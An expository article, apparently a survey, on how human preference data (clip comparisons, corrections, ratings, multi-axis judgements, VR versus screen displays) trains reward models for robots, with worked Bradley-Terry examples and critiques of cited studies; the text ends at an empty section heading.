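# Sources of human preference data for training robot reward models

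## How a robot learns a reward from human choices

In robotics, a reward model is a learned function that scores a robot's behaviour. Engineers use the scores to train the robot or to choose among its possible behaviours. Much of the data for such a model can come from people, who compare video clips of a robot, compare two settings of a machine after feeling each one work, push a moving arm onto a better path, or do the task themselves. A mathematical model of human choice is then needed to convert these acts into scores.

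*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm's state at any instant is the positions and velocities of its joints, and its action is the torques its motors apply. The sequence of states and actions from cabinet to table is a trajectory, and a short piece of it, such as the two seconds in which the mug passes over the person's laptop, is a segment. The robot picks each action by a rule called its policy. One policy might keep the mug level and move slowly, while another might swing it across the table and tilt it. A reward function gives each step a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected total of those numbers, usually with later steps counting for a little less.

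### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

An engineer could give the arm a point for a mug that stands on the table and subtract some for tilt. That leaves out the height at which the arm crosses the laptop, its speed near the person's face, and anything else nobody thought to include. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula that roughly captures such a task often produces a robot that scores well without doing what people wanted. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the handcrafted rewards used on real robots as complex, brittle and the product of long trial and error.

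Even an established reward formula can fail to match the judgments of people who watch the robot. OpenAI Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, subtracts reward for large motor torques. Observers cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between pairs of animated segments, with each segment's total reward under the written formula displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In one kind of comparison, most of them picked the segment with the lower total, because motion that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. The study is too small to establish how common this is.

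Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward formula, but people cannot control every robot well, especially one with many joints and a shape unlike their own. They can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. Scoring everything the robot does would take them too long, since reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model reduces this work. Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of the robot's interactions and used the learned function to score the rest.

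Human preference labels for robot trajectories remain scarce, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) noted in *Robometer*. They trained a general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, and built comparisons without further labelling by pairing a success with a failure, a video that fits the instruction with one that does not, and a video that runs forward with one that partly rewinds. Such pairs show which attempt got further with the task, but give little evidence of how a person would like it done, such as whether they would want a mug carried lower. Automatic scores have not fully replaced human ones for judging the task itself either. When Lee and colleagues trained real robots with their own reward model, it narrowed but did not close the gap to rewards that people supplied.

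### From a choice to a number

A choice between two segments records which one a person preferred and leaves out by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the missing link. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden reward, and that the chance of preferring one behaviour rises with its lead in reward along a logistic curve. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the steps of segment A. Then

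P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

Chess ratings work in a similar way: a difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. To train the reward model, an engineer looks up the probability that it gave to the answer the person actually chose, and takes the negative logarithm:

loss = −ln P(the person's answer),

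added up over all the comparisons. Training changes the parameters of the reward model so that this total falls.

Suppose the model gives a level carry a reward of 2 and a tilted one a reward of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the chance that a person prefers the level carry is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if she prefers the level carry and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if she prefers the tilted one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly her answer changes the rewards. Choosing the level carry moves the two rewards apart with a strength of 0.27, and choosing the tilted one moves them together with a strength of 0.73. An answer therefore has more effect when the model gave it a low probability, even if the person chose it by mistake.

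The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training a policy. The size of one unit of reward depends on how noisy people's choices are. Many versions of the model make this explicit by multiplying every reward by a rationality coefficient, β. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and raising β from 1 to 2 increases the preference for the level carry from 73% to 88%.

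The logistic curve implies that people almost never err when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. This lowers a probability of 73% to 71% and keeps the probability from exceeding 95%, however wide the gap. They counted a verdict of "equally good" as half a vote for each segment. A probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, can instead give ties their own probability. The regret model is a larger change. It assumes that people judge how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available, instead of adding up its rewards.

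### Other feedback as a choice among options

Pressing down on a moving arm does not look like an answer to a question. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to read it as one. On their account a person who gives feedback picks from a set of options, and each option stands for a trajectory (or, in looser kinds of feedback such as spoken instructions, for a group of them). The person tends to pick the option whose trajectory has the higher reward:

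P(option c) = exp(β × R(trajectory of c)) / the sum of the same expression over every option in the set.

With two options and β = 1, this is again the Bradley-Terry model. Kinds of feedback differ in the set of options and in the rule that links each option to trajectories.

| What the person does | The set of options | The trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
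| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That same trajectory |
| Corrects a moving arm | Every shift of the arm's position the person could have made | The robot's own trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position, with its start and end in place |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or leaving it alone | The robot stays where it stopped, or finishes what it was doing |

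In the mug example, the arm comes across too high, and the person pushes it down by ten centimetres. She could have pushed it down by five or twenty, pushed it sideways, or left it alone. Her push occurs at only one instant, so the method also bends the neighbouring stretch of the path to produce a complete, lower trajectory. The robot can then infer that this trajectory probably has a higher reward than the ones her other options would have produced.

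The option set also determines what the robot can learn from a person's choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and chooses the second, the robot can rule out rewards that favour the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. The robot does learn about the goal if the person demonstrates the path around the rug, because they could have demonstrated a path that never reached the goal. A correction gives no information about the goal, because every trajectory it could produce has the same end point.

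Comparisons show the person's options on the screen, but for demonstrations and corrections the analyst has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose a person demonstrates the mug task at the joystick's top speed. If the analyst counts faster trajectories among her options, the inferred reward will favor slow movement.

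Analysts differ in which alternatives they compare a person's correction or demonstration with. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a correction as a choice between two options, the corrected trajectory and the robot's original one. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) paired each demonstration with the behaviour of a random policy. This worked better than pairing it with other imperfect behaviour, though the feedback came from a program, not people. The reward learned from a correction or demonstration therefore depends partly on alternatives that the analyst chose and the person never saw.

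### Judgements outside a task and preferences during one

Feedback also differs in whether the person giving it is involved in the task. An abstract comparison is a choice between two robot behaviours that a person watches or reads about without taking part in the task. An in-task preference is one that a person states, or shows by acting, while doing the task or using the robot. Someone at a desk who picks the better of two clips of the arm makes an abstract comparison. The person at the table, who can feel how close the arm comes and whose laptop is under the mug, shows an in-task preference when she presses the arm down.

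Economists similarly distinguish between stated and revealed preference data. Fiebig and Yoo, in *Econometrics of Stated Preferences*, define stated preference data as records of what people say they would do in a hypothetical but realistic situation. Revealed preference data record what people chose in actual markets. Analysts infer preferences from both kinds of data. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, say that a robot learns from stated preferences when it asks its user for a ranking, and from revealed preferences when it draws inferences from the user's behaviour.

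Whether a preference is abstract or in-task is separate from whether it is stated or revealed. If the arm brings a person coffee twice, in two different ways, and she then says she liked the second way better, she has stated a preference during the task, whereas her push on the arm reveals one. Conversely, someone might choose between two clips knowing that the robot will serve her that evening in the way she picks. She chooses outside the task, but her choice has consequences, much like the binding choices economists use to check survey answers.

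Actions are also an imperfect guide to what people want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from that person's actual interests. They list circumstances in which the two differ, including complexity, lack of experience and passive acceptance of a default. Their evidence on defaults comes from retirement savings at four American firms. Six months after hiring, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the plan where they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% where the firm enrolled them automatically. A robot's planned trajectory is also a default. In the table above, a person who leaves the robot alone counts as having chosen its trajectory over a halt. Given the savings figures, this probably reads too much into doing nothing.

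### Three tests of a data source

Researchers can evaluate a source of preference data by testing whether a reward model trained on it predicts held-out answers, which are answers from the same person that were not used in training. They can also test whether the model predicts what people later do or choose, or whether people judge a robot trained with it to behave better. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others.

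Held-out accuracy, the share of answers kept out of training that the model predicts correctly, is the easiest to measure, but noise in the answers limits how high it can be. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the two options in every pair differ in reward by 1, even a perfect reward model predicts only 73% of answers correctly. Under the same assumptions, a person who answers the same question twice, independently, gives the same answer 61% of the time. Without this rate, called retest agreement, a held-out accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret.

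A reward model can predict people's answers well and still fail to predict what they later do. The best evidence on how well survey choices match real ones comes from outside robotics. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Health studies often found negligible differences, consumer and transport studies commonly found significant ones, and environmental studies had mixed results. Many studies found a bias in whether people opt in and in the total they would pay, but not in the rate at which they trade one attribute against another. If choices about robots follow that pattern, a person's choices between clips could show how she weighs spilling against speed but mislead about whether she would use the arm at all.

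A robot can perform badly even when its reward model predicts preferences accurately. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, labelled using a known true reward. In a task where a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm, the reward model predicted 92.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, against 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, the reward model's accuracy was 97.6%, and the robot succeeded in 60% of attempts with the learned reward, against 99% with the true one. In both tasks the learned reward rated the worse robot above the better one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the policy training. Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, but a robot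 seeking high reward moves into behaviour that neither set contains.

Lee and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They took reward models at several stages of training, measured their error on held-out episodes of three simulated tasks, and then trained robots with each. The correlation between reward model accuracy and robot performance was 0.83. The two findings are compatible, because better reward models tend to train better robots across a range from poor to good, but a particular model with a high score can still fail. Lee and colleagues also started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, which may have kept their robots close to familiar behaviour. Their labels were progress scores from a simulator, not human preferences. Both studies judged the final robots by the simulator's measure, which is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

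A reward can also train a robot well without being accurate. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of rewards that track progress through a task, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimate of progress may be unfit for controlling a robot as it moves. Christiano and colleagues saw a case of this kind with a simulated four-legged robot. They asked people to favour an upright posture, and the resulting labels trained the robot better than synthetic labels that matched the true reward exactly, although the result with human labels came from a single run.

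A reward model that accurately predicts what people do can still produce a bad robot, because it also predicts their lapses, and a robot trained on it may act on those lapses as if they were what people want. Franklin and Ashton argue, without testing it experimentally, that the robot can also change the preferences it is trying to learn, since people form new preferences from what they have got used to doing. So when a prediction fails, the data may have been wrong about the person, or the person may have changed after some weeks with the robot.

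## Comparing recordings of robot behaviour

In the most common kind of abstract comparison, a person answers a query by watching two recordings of a robot and saying which is better. Today's procedure comes from two 2017 papers that built on older research into learning from rankings. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on hundreds or thousands of answers about short clips. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, worked with a simulated car and looked for the most informative queries.

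### The procedure

Engineers first gather trajectories of mixed quality, because recordings of only competent robots would not show what people dislike. For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest from the policy as it improved, asking fewer questions over time. When they tried collecting every answer at the start, using computer-generated answers, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Sadigh and colleagues used a program that computed new pairs of trajectories obeying the physics of the car, rather than relying on existing recordings. It learned the reward faster than versions that skipped this step or did not select their queries.

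The engineers then show raters pairs of clips. Christiano and colleagues used robot clips that lasted 1.5 seconds. Raters needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true. The two clips in a pair usually began from different positions, so a robot can look worse simply because it started in a worse position.

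A rater could choose either clip, call a tie, or click "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" pairs. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The reward model trained on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, the policy trained on the reward model's scores, and the improved policy supplied new clips. With 700 computer-generated answers per task, this loop nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Human answers were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as computer-generated ones. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, by answering 900 queries themselves in less than an hour.

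For the standard tasks, however, the raters worked from a written guide. With the one-legged robot, for example, they had to favour movement to the right and use height only to break ties. Their answers show how well a reward model can recover a goal that researchers have already written down. Someone choosing between two ways for a robot to carry her mug has no such guide, and other people may choose differently.

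For personal preferences of this kind, researchers often use a much simpler reward model that needs far fewer answers. It describes a trajectory by a few measured features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and adds them up with weights:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The program keeps many candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely that answer would be under those weights, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Since a user may answer only 20 or 30 queries, the choice of pairs matters a good deal.

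### Choosing the pairs

The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. Many random pairs are a waste of the person's time, because the program could have predicted the answer. Sadigh and colleagues instead used volume removal, which favours the query expected to eliminate the most probability from the set of candidates. For a choice between A and B,

expected volume removed = 1 − [P(A)² + P(B)²],

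where P(A) and P(B) are the chances of each answer, averaged over all the candidates. The result is highest, at 0.5, when the program gives each answer a chance of 50%.

A prediction of 50% can arise in two ways. Half the candidates may firmly predict A and the other half B, in which case the answer will show which half is right. Or the two trajectories may look the same, so that every candidate gives each a 50% chance. The formula gives both cases the same score. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the same trajectory twice earns the highest possible score. They argued that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to stop at some other pair that scores higher than similar pairs.

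One example is a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the person's ideal. A person who never made mistakes would reveal whether her ideal was above or below 5 by choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, but hardly anyone could tell those speeds apart. Choosing between 2 and 8 would reveal the same thing and is far easier. If the reward drops by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose ideal is 3 will choose 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, compared with 98% for 2 over 8.

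Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing pairs by mutual information, also called information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer | candidate).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program had the person's true weights, because she finds the choice hard. Under the assumptions above, the two rules score four pairs as follows.

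| Pair | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same speed twice | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2 and 8 m/s | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| A clean reach and one that breaks the plate, if 99% of people prefer the clean one whatever their ideal speed | 0.02 | 0 |

Both rules reject the comparison involving the broken plate because its answer is obvious beforehand. Only information gain distinguishes the useful speed comparison from the nearly useless one, scoring the useful one about a hundred times higher.

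In four simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random pairs. They then tested both rules on 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in shuffled order. People found the information-gain queries easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with information gain. The participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand, to encourage consistent answers, so ordinary users may answer less consistently. The study with people had no random pairs, so it could not measure how much information gain improves on random choice.

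Neural-network reward models have too many parameters for a list of candidate weights. Christiano and colleagues approximated the idea by training three networks on different samples of the answers and showing people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Two identical clips would never be chosen, because every network would predict a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

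Another remedy for pairs that are too close is to let people say so. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer, governed by the smallest difference δ that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))],

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

P(B) follows the same formula as P(A), with A and B exchanged. With δ = 1, a person calls two equally good trajectories equal 46% of the time, and two that differ in reward by 3 only 10% of the time. In simulation, the extra option reduced wrong answers. The same researchers also derived a stopping rule, which assigns each query a penalty, such as the time it takes, and ends the questioning once no remaining query's expected information exceeds its penalty.

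A well-chosen pair of recordings can still mislead the person about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The robot's most informative query may pair a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that doesn't, and the person concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking. Habibian and colleagues therefore also scored each query by how well it would convey what the robot had already learned. Robots that balanced gaining information with conveying what they had learned were as quick to learn as those that sought only information, and their users better understood what the robots had learned.

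### Getting more from each answer

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, however well a program picks the pair. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration shows what a person would do at every moment, while a comparison gives one verdict on a whole trajectory. This is one reason to combine the two. He also discusses other kinds of comparison, including picking the best of several trajectories, ranking them, and saying how much better one is than another.

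People can also explain their choice. In a feature query, the program asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in f between the two trajectories|),

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β again measures how consistently people answer. Suppose a passenger prefers a car that drives more slowly and keeps further from other traffic. Her choice fits a strong dislike of speed, a strong dislike of tailgating, or some of each. If she names distance, the program can shift probability towards candidates that give distance more weight.

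Basu and colleagues had ten students with driving experience answer 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query. They learned a separate reward from each set, then had the students choose between the resulting trajectories in ten new driving scenes. The students chose the trajectory from the feature-query reward 74% of the time. However, the sample was small, and each comparison with a feature query contained two questions, so the students had put more work into that reward.

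A pilot study suggested that feature queries also make people's comparisons more reliable. The estimated consistency of their choices, β, was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. At these values, a person comparing two trajectories whose rewards differ by half a unit would choose the better one 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% without. Basu and colleagues suspect that their program was partly responsible, because it picked pairs that differed in only a few features when it planned to ask a feature query. Feature queries require features that ordinary people can understand, which rules out most of what a neural network computes internally.

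To give a rating, a person watches a single trajectory and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Two bad trajectories can both get a low rating, whereas a comparison can only record that they are equal. A rating on a five-class scale can also carry up to 2.3 bits of information, if people use all five classes equally often. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model on ratings. The method draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's predicted rank and its rating.

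Experiments on six simulated robot tasks tested this method against three comparison methods and an older rating method. This method learned faster than all the others in three tasks and reached a higher final reward in four. Every method received the same number of answers, so the comparison methods required watching twice as many trajectories. But a program gave all the answers, and it assigned ratings from the true reward with perfect consistency.

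Human ratings are less regular than simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight participants for 100 ratings per task. Some divided the trajectories into four classes and others into as many as twelve, and they often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. Even so, robots trained on these ratings did almost as well as robots trained on simulated ones, and the participants reported a light workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them made comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether people find ratings or comparisons easier. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study by White and colleagues (2024), in which ratings took less mental effort than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than numerical scores. In their experiments on scores, the reward model had to reproduce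 exact totals, which is harder than putting trajectories in the right order. A direct test would have the same people repeat both ratings and comparisons, and measure how well their answers agree each time. Neither Kharyal and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues report such a test.

With a slider, a person still compares two trajectories but can also indicate how much better one is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, found that slider answers improved learning in simulation, and two user studies also suggested an improvement. The method depends on people using the slider's range consistently. There is some reason to doubt that they do, given the participants who divided similar trajectories into anywhere from four to twelve classes.

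### Freeform Preference Learning

The longer a task is, the harder it is to say which of two recordings is better overall. Suppose one robot moves a slice of toast to a plate with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula and drops the toast. People may disagree about which did better, and one person may answer differently on different days. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the qualities that matter, or "axes", such as speed, hygiene or care, and compare the two videos on each.

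A single reward model handles every axis. It is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, and it takes the name of the axis as part of its input. At each moment t it produces a score g from the camera images up to that point, and the scores add up to the reward:

R(trajectory | axis) = Σ g(images from the start to t, axis), summed over every moment t.

The researchers then applied the Bradley-Terry model to each axis separately. The loss for a pair is the sum of the losses on the axes where the annotator expressed a preference. The researchers dropped the label for any axis on which the annotator called the trajectories equal. Because each axis is ordinary text, the reward model can treat "fast" and "speed" as related even though they came from different annotators.

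Torne and colleagues labelled each recorded trajectory with its scores on a chosen set of axes. They trained the policy to reproduce the recorded actions when given those scores, rather than to maximise a single total. To get good behaviour, they gave the robot high scores as a target. They then used recordings of its new attempts in the next round of comparisons. As a robot got better at folding shorts, annotators paid less attention to whether it made each fold and more to wrinkles and final alignment.

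The researchers tested their method and two alternatives on a real robot arm in four tasks, running each method 20 times per task. The table gives the success rates. "Single preference" uses one overall judgement per pair, with extra pairs to make up for the smaller number of labels. "Filtered imitation" copies the original demonstrations together with the robot's own successful runs.

| Task | Freeform preferences | Single preference | Filtered imitation |
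|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

Torne and colleagues report a gain of 38 percentage points over filtered imitation, the next-best method on average. The lead over single preferences is 41 points. Part of the 38-point gain comes from the cube task, in which the robot had to use whichever of three bowls the researchers requested. A single overall score cannot convey that request. Without the cube task, the lead over filtered imitation is still large, at 33 points. The evidence is strongest for the toast task. In the shorts task, with 20 runs per method and standard errors of about 10 points, the 25-point lead over single preferences could be partly luck. The single-preference robot also trained on fewer labels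 in that task, because matching the number would have cost too much.

Annotators invented their own axes only in the toast task. In the other three tasks, the researchers set the axes in advance, so those results are stronger support for comparing on several axes than for letting people name them. In the toast task, annotators made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, about five per pair, under 41 labels. Many of the labels were synonyms, and the researchers sorted them into six topics. The policy used five axes: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating.

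Each label took less time because the annotator watched a pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. Torne and colleagues put the speed-up per label at about 1.85 times. With five labels per pair, each pair therefore took roughly 2.7 times as long as it would have with a single question. An hour of work produces more labels about fewer pairs, which is worthwhile only if the additional axes matter to the user.

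Results in simulation were more mixed. In a task where the robot had to put two objects in the right containers in the right order, policies trained on freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time (standard error 9 points) and those trained on single preferences 79% (standard error 6 points), a difference within the error. Freeform preferences had a much clearer advantage when the robot had to combine qualities that no demonstration had combined. The demonstrations showed a nut going quickly onto a left-hand peg or slowly onto a right-hand one. Given high target scores for both speed and the right-hand peg, the freeform policy placed the nut on the right-hand peg in about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 for the single-preference policy trained with the same number of labels.

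How the policy uses the reward also matters. Torne and colleagues trained another policy that averaged the scores on all the axes and gave more weight to imitating high-scoring trajectories. It succeeded only 18% of the time in the task with two objects, although its reward model was trained on the same kind of multi-axis judgements. The single-preference and freeform robots used the same policy training, so comparing those two is a better way to judge the value of the data.

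### What a recording leaves out

Viewers can judge only what a recording shows, and contact forces, like motor torques, are barely visible. Annotators in the toast task could mark a robot down for tearing the bread, but a video shows little about how hard the spatula pressed on a slice that did not tear. Viewers also cannot feel how stiff an arm is when someone takes a cup from it, or how much effort it takes to push the arm aside. Adding more axes does not solve this, because an annotator who names "gentleness" still has to guess it from the video.

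Viewers also experience few of the consequences of the behaviour they judge. In the driving study, Basu and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to ride in the car, and the car trained with feature queries scored higher. The participants had only watched it in a simulator, and none had sat through a sharp turn or arrived late because of a cautious merge. Similarly, a viewer who watches a robot lay one table may well choose a slow, careful robot over a quicker, rougher one, while someone who has to wait for it before every meal might accept some clatter in exchange for speed.

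## How the display and physical contact change people's answers

Someone who watches a robot on a flat screen has to imagine how close it would come to her. A virtual reality headset shows her the robot at full size from where she would stand, and in a room with a real robot she can see the distance directly. If people gave the same answers in all three situations, researchers could use the cheapest. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) compared the screen with the headset.

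### One set of paths in three displays

In the simulation, a small wheeled robot drove to a goal past boxes and a person who stood still. Four policies, trained to take different routes, controlled the robot between the same start and goal points, which gave 500 pairs of paths. Each of 31 participants judged 25 of these pairs three times, once per display, giving 2,325 answers. In virtual reality, participants took the place of the simulated person. The first-person video showed the same viewpoint on a desktop screen, with a camera that followed the robot. The top-down video showed the whole path from above, with a wooden mannequin in place of the person. Participants watched the two paths one after the other, could not replay them, and had to choose one. The displays, and the pairs within each display, appeared in random order.

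About 81% of participants ranked the headset as the most useful display for rating the robot. Participants also felt more confident in their judgements with the headset than with either video. Their answers in any two displays matched about two-thirds of the time.

| Displays compared | Same answer | Standard deviation across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and top-down video | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
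| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| Top-down and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the display, and advise researchers to keep to one display when they collect or merge data.

### Separating the display from noise

The agreement figures alone do not support that conclusion. People also contradict themselves when they see the same pair twice in the same display, and the study did not measure how often. Suppose each participant has one fixed preference for each pair and gives the wrong answer 19% of the time, independently, whatever the display. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

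agreement = 0.81² + 0.19² = 0.656 + 0.036 = 69.2%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even with no display effect, people choose the lower-reward path about 19% of the time when two paths differ in reward by 1.45. This matches the error rate observed for virtual reality and the top-down video.

If the error rate were lower, some of the disagreement could come from a real effect of the display. The next table gives the share of pairs on which a change of display would have to reverse a person's preference to lower agreement to 69.2%.

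| Wrong answers in each display | Retest agreement within a display | Preferences the display would have to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 31% |
| 5% | 91% | 26% |
| 10% | 82% | 20% |
| 15% | 75% | 11% |
| 19% | 69% | 0% |

Nobody knows which row applies. *EnQuery* (2024), which introduced the method that generated the pairs, argues that a shared start and goal make answers more repeatable, but leaves testing this to future work. Other studies of robot navigation have asked people to score the same scene twice, with mixed results. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each rescored 200 scenes. Each person's agreement with their own earlier scores was "almost perfect" on one question and generally lower on a second, which involved how efficiently the robot reached its goal. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation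 Benchmarking* (2025) repeated five questions and excluded eight raters for very low self-consistency. Both studies collected scores, so neither gives an error rate for choices between two paths. De Heuvel and colleagues could have measured that rate by repeating a few pairs within each display, as some researchers do with the settings of exoskeletons (wearable robots).

The pattern across displays looks more like noise than an effect of immersion. If the headset changed people's preferences, the two flat videos should agree better with each other than with virtual reality. They agreed about two points less, which is within the margin of error. Virtual reality and the top-down video differ in both immersion and viewpoint, yet they agreed at least as often as displays that differ in only one of these. de Heuvel and colleagues also point to the considerable variation among participants. But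 with only 25 pairs per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about nine points, which accounts for nearly all of the first figure in the table and a good part of the other two.

The direction of the changes is better evidence for a display effect. When participants changed their answer between virtual reality and a video, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths in the video, even though these sometimes took the robot closer to the person. In virtual reality, they accepted more curved paths and more often chose the one that left the person room. If errors are equally common in every display, they should not favour either kind of path. But the researchers did not test these shifts for statistical significance, because they had not controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. A path that leaves more room will often be longer too, so it is hard to tell whether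 people were responding to the room or the length.

Even a real shift in answers can occur without any change in preferences. Suppose people always prefer more room but find distance harder to judge on video, so that they answer wrongly 15% of the time in virtual reality and 23% of the time on video. Agreement would again be 69%, and in 63% of the changed answers people would choose the roomier path in virtual reality but not on video. Participants did report a clearer sense of space with the headset than with the first-person video. The explanation matters to an engineer because collecting more answers reduces the effect of random errors, but if the display changes what people want, she has to decide which display to trust.

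### The three trained robots

de Heuvel and colleagues then trained one reward model on the 775 answers from each display. Each policy learned from a mixture of 20% learned reward and 80% ordinary task reward, which covered such things as reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. A fourth policy used only the task reward. The table gives averages over 1,000 random scenes.

| Measure | Virtual reality | Top-down video | First-person video | No preference data |
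|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Area under the path (smaller is straighter) | 2.2 m² | 1.8 m² | 3.4 m² | 2.1 m² |
| Collisions | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

As people's answers would suggest, the policy trained on virtual reality data left the person 13 cm more room than the policy trained on top-down data, which drove straighter. The policy without preference data fell between them on both measures.

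The robot trained on the first-person answers took the longest and most roundabout routes, even though participants had favoured shorter and straighter paths on both videos than in virtual reality. Something besides the answers must have shaped its behaviour. Reinforcement learning can produce different policies from the same reward when the random starting conditions change, and the researchers report only one policy per display. The 13 cm could therefore be partly an accident of training. Several runs per display would show how much clearance varies when the data stay the same. The researchers also did not ask people to judge the trained robots, so it is unknown whether anyone would prefer the extra room.

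### Video compared with a robot in the room

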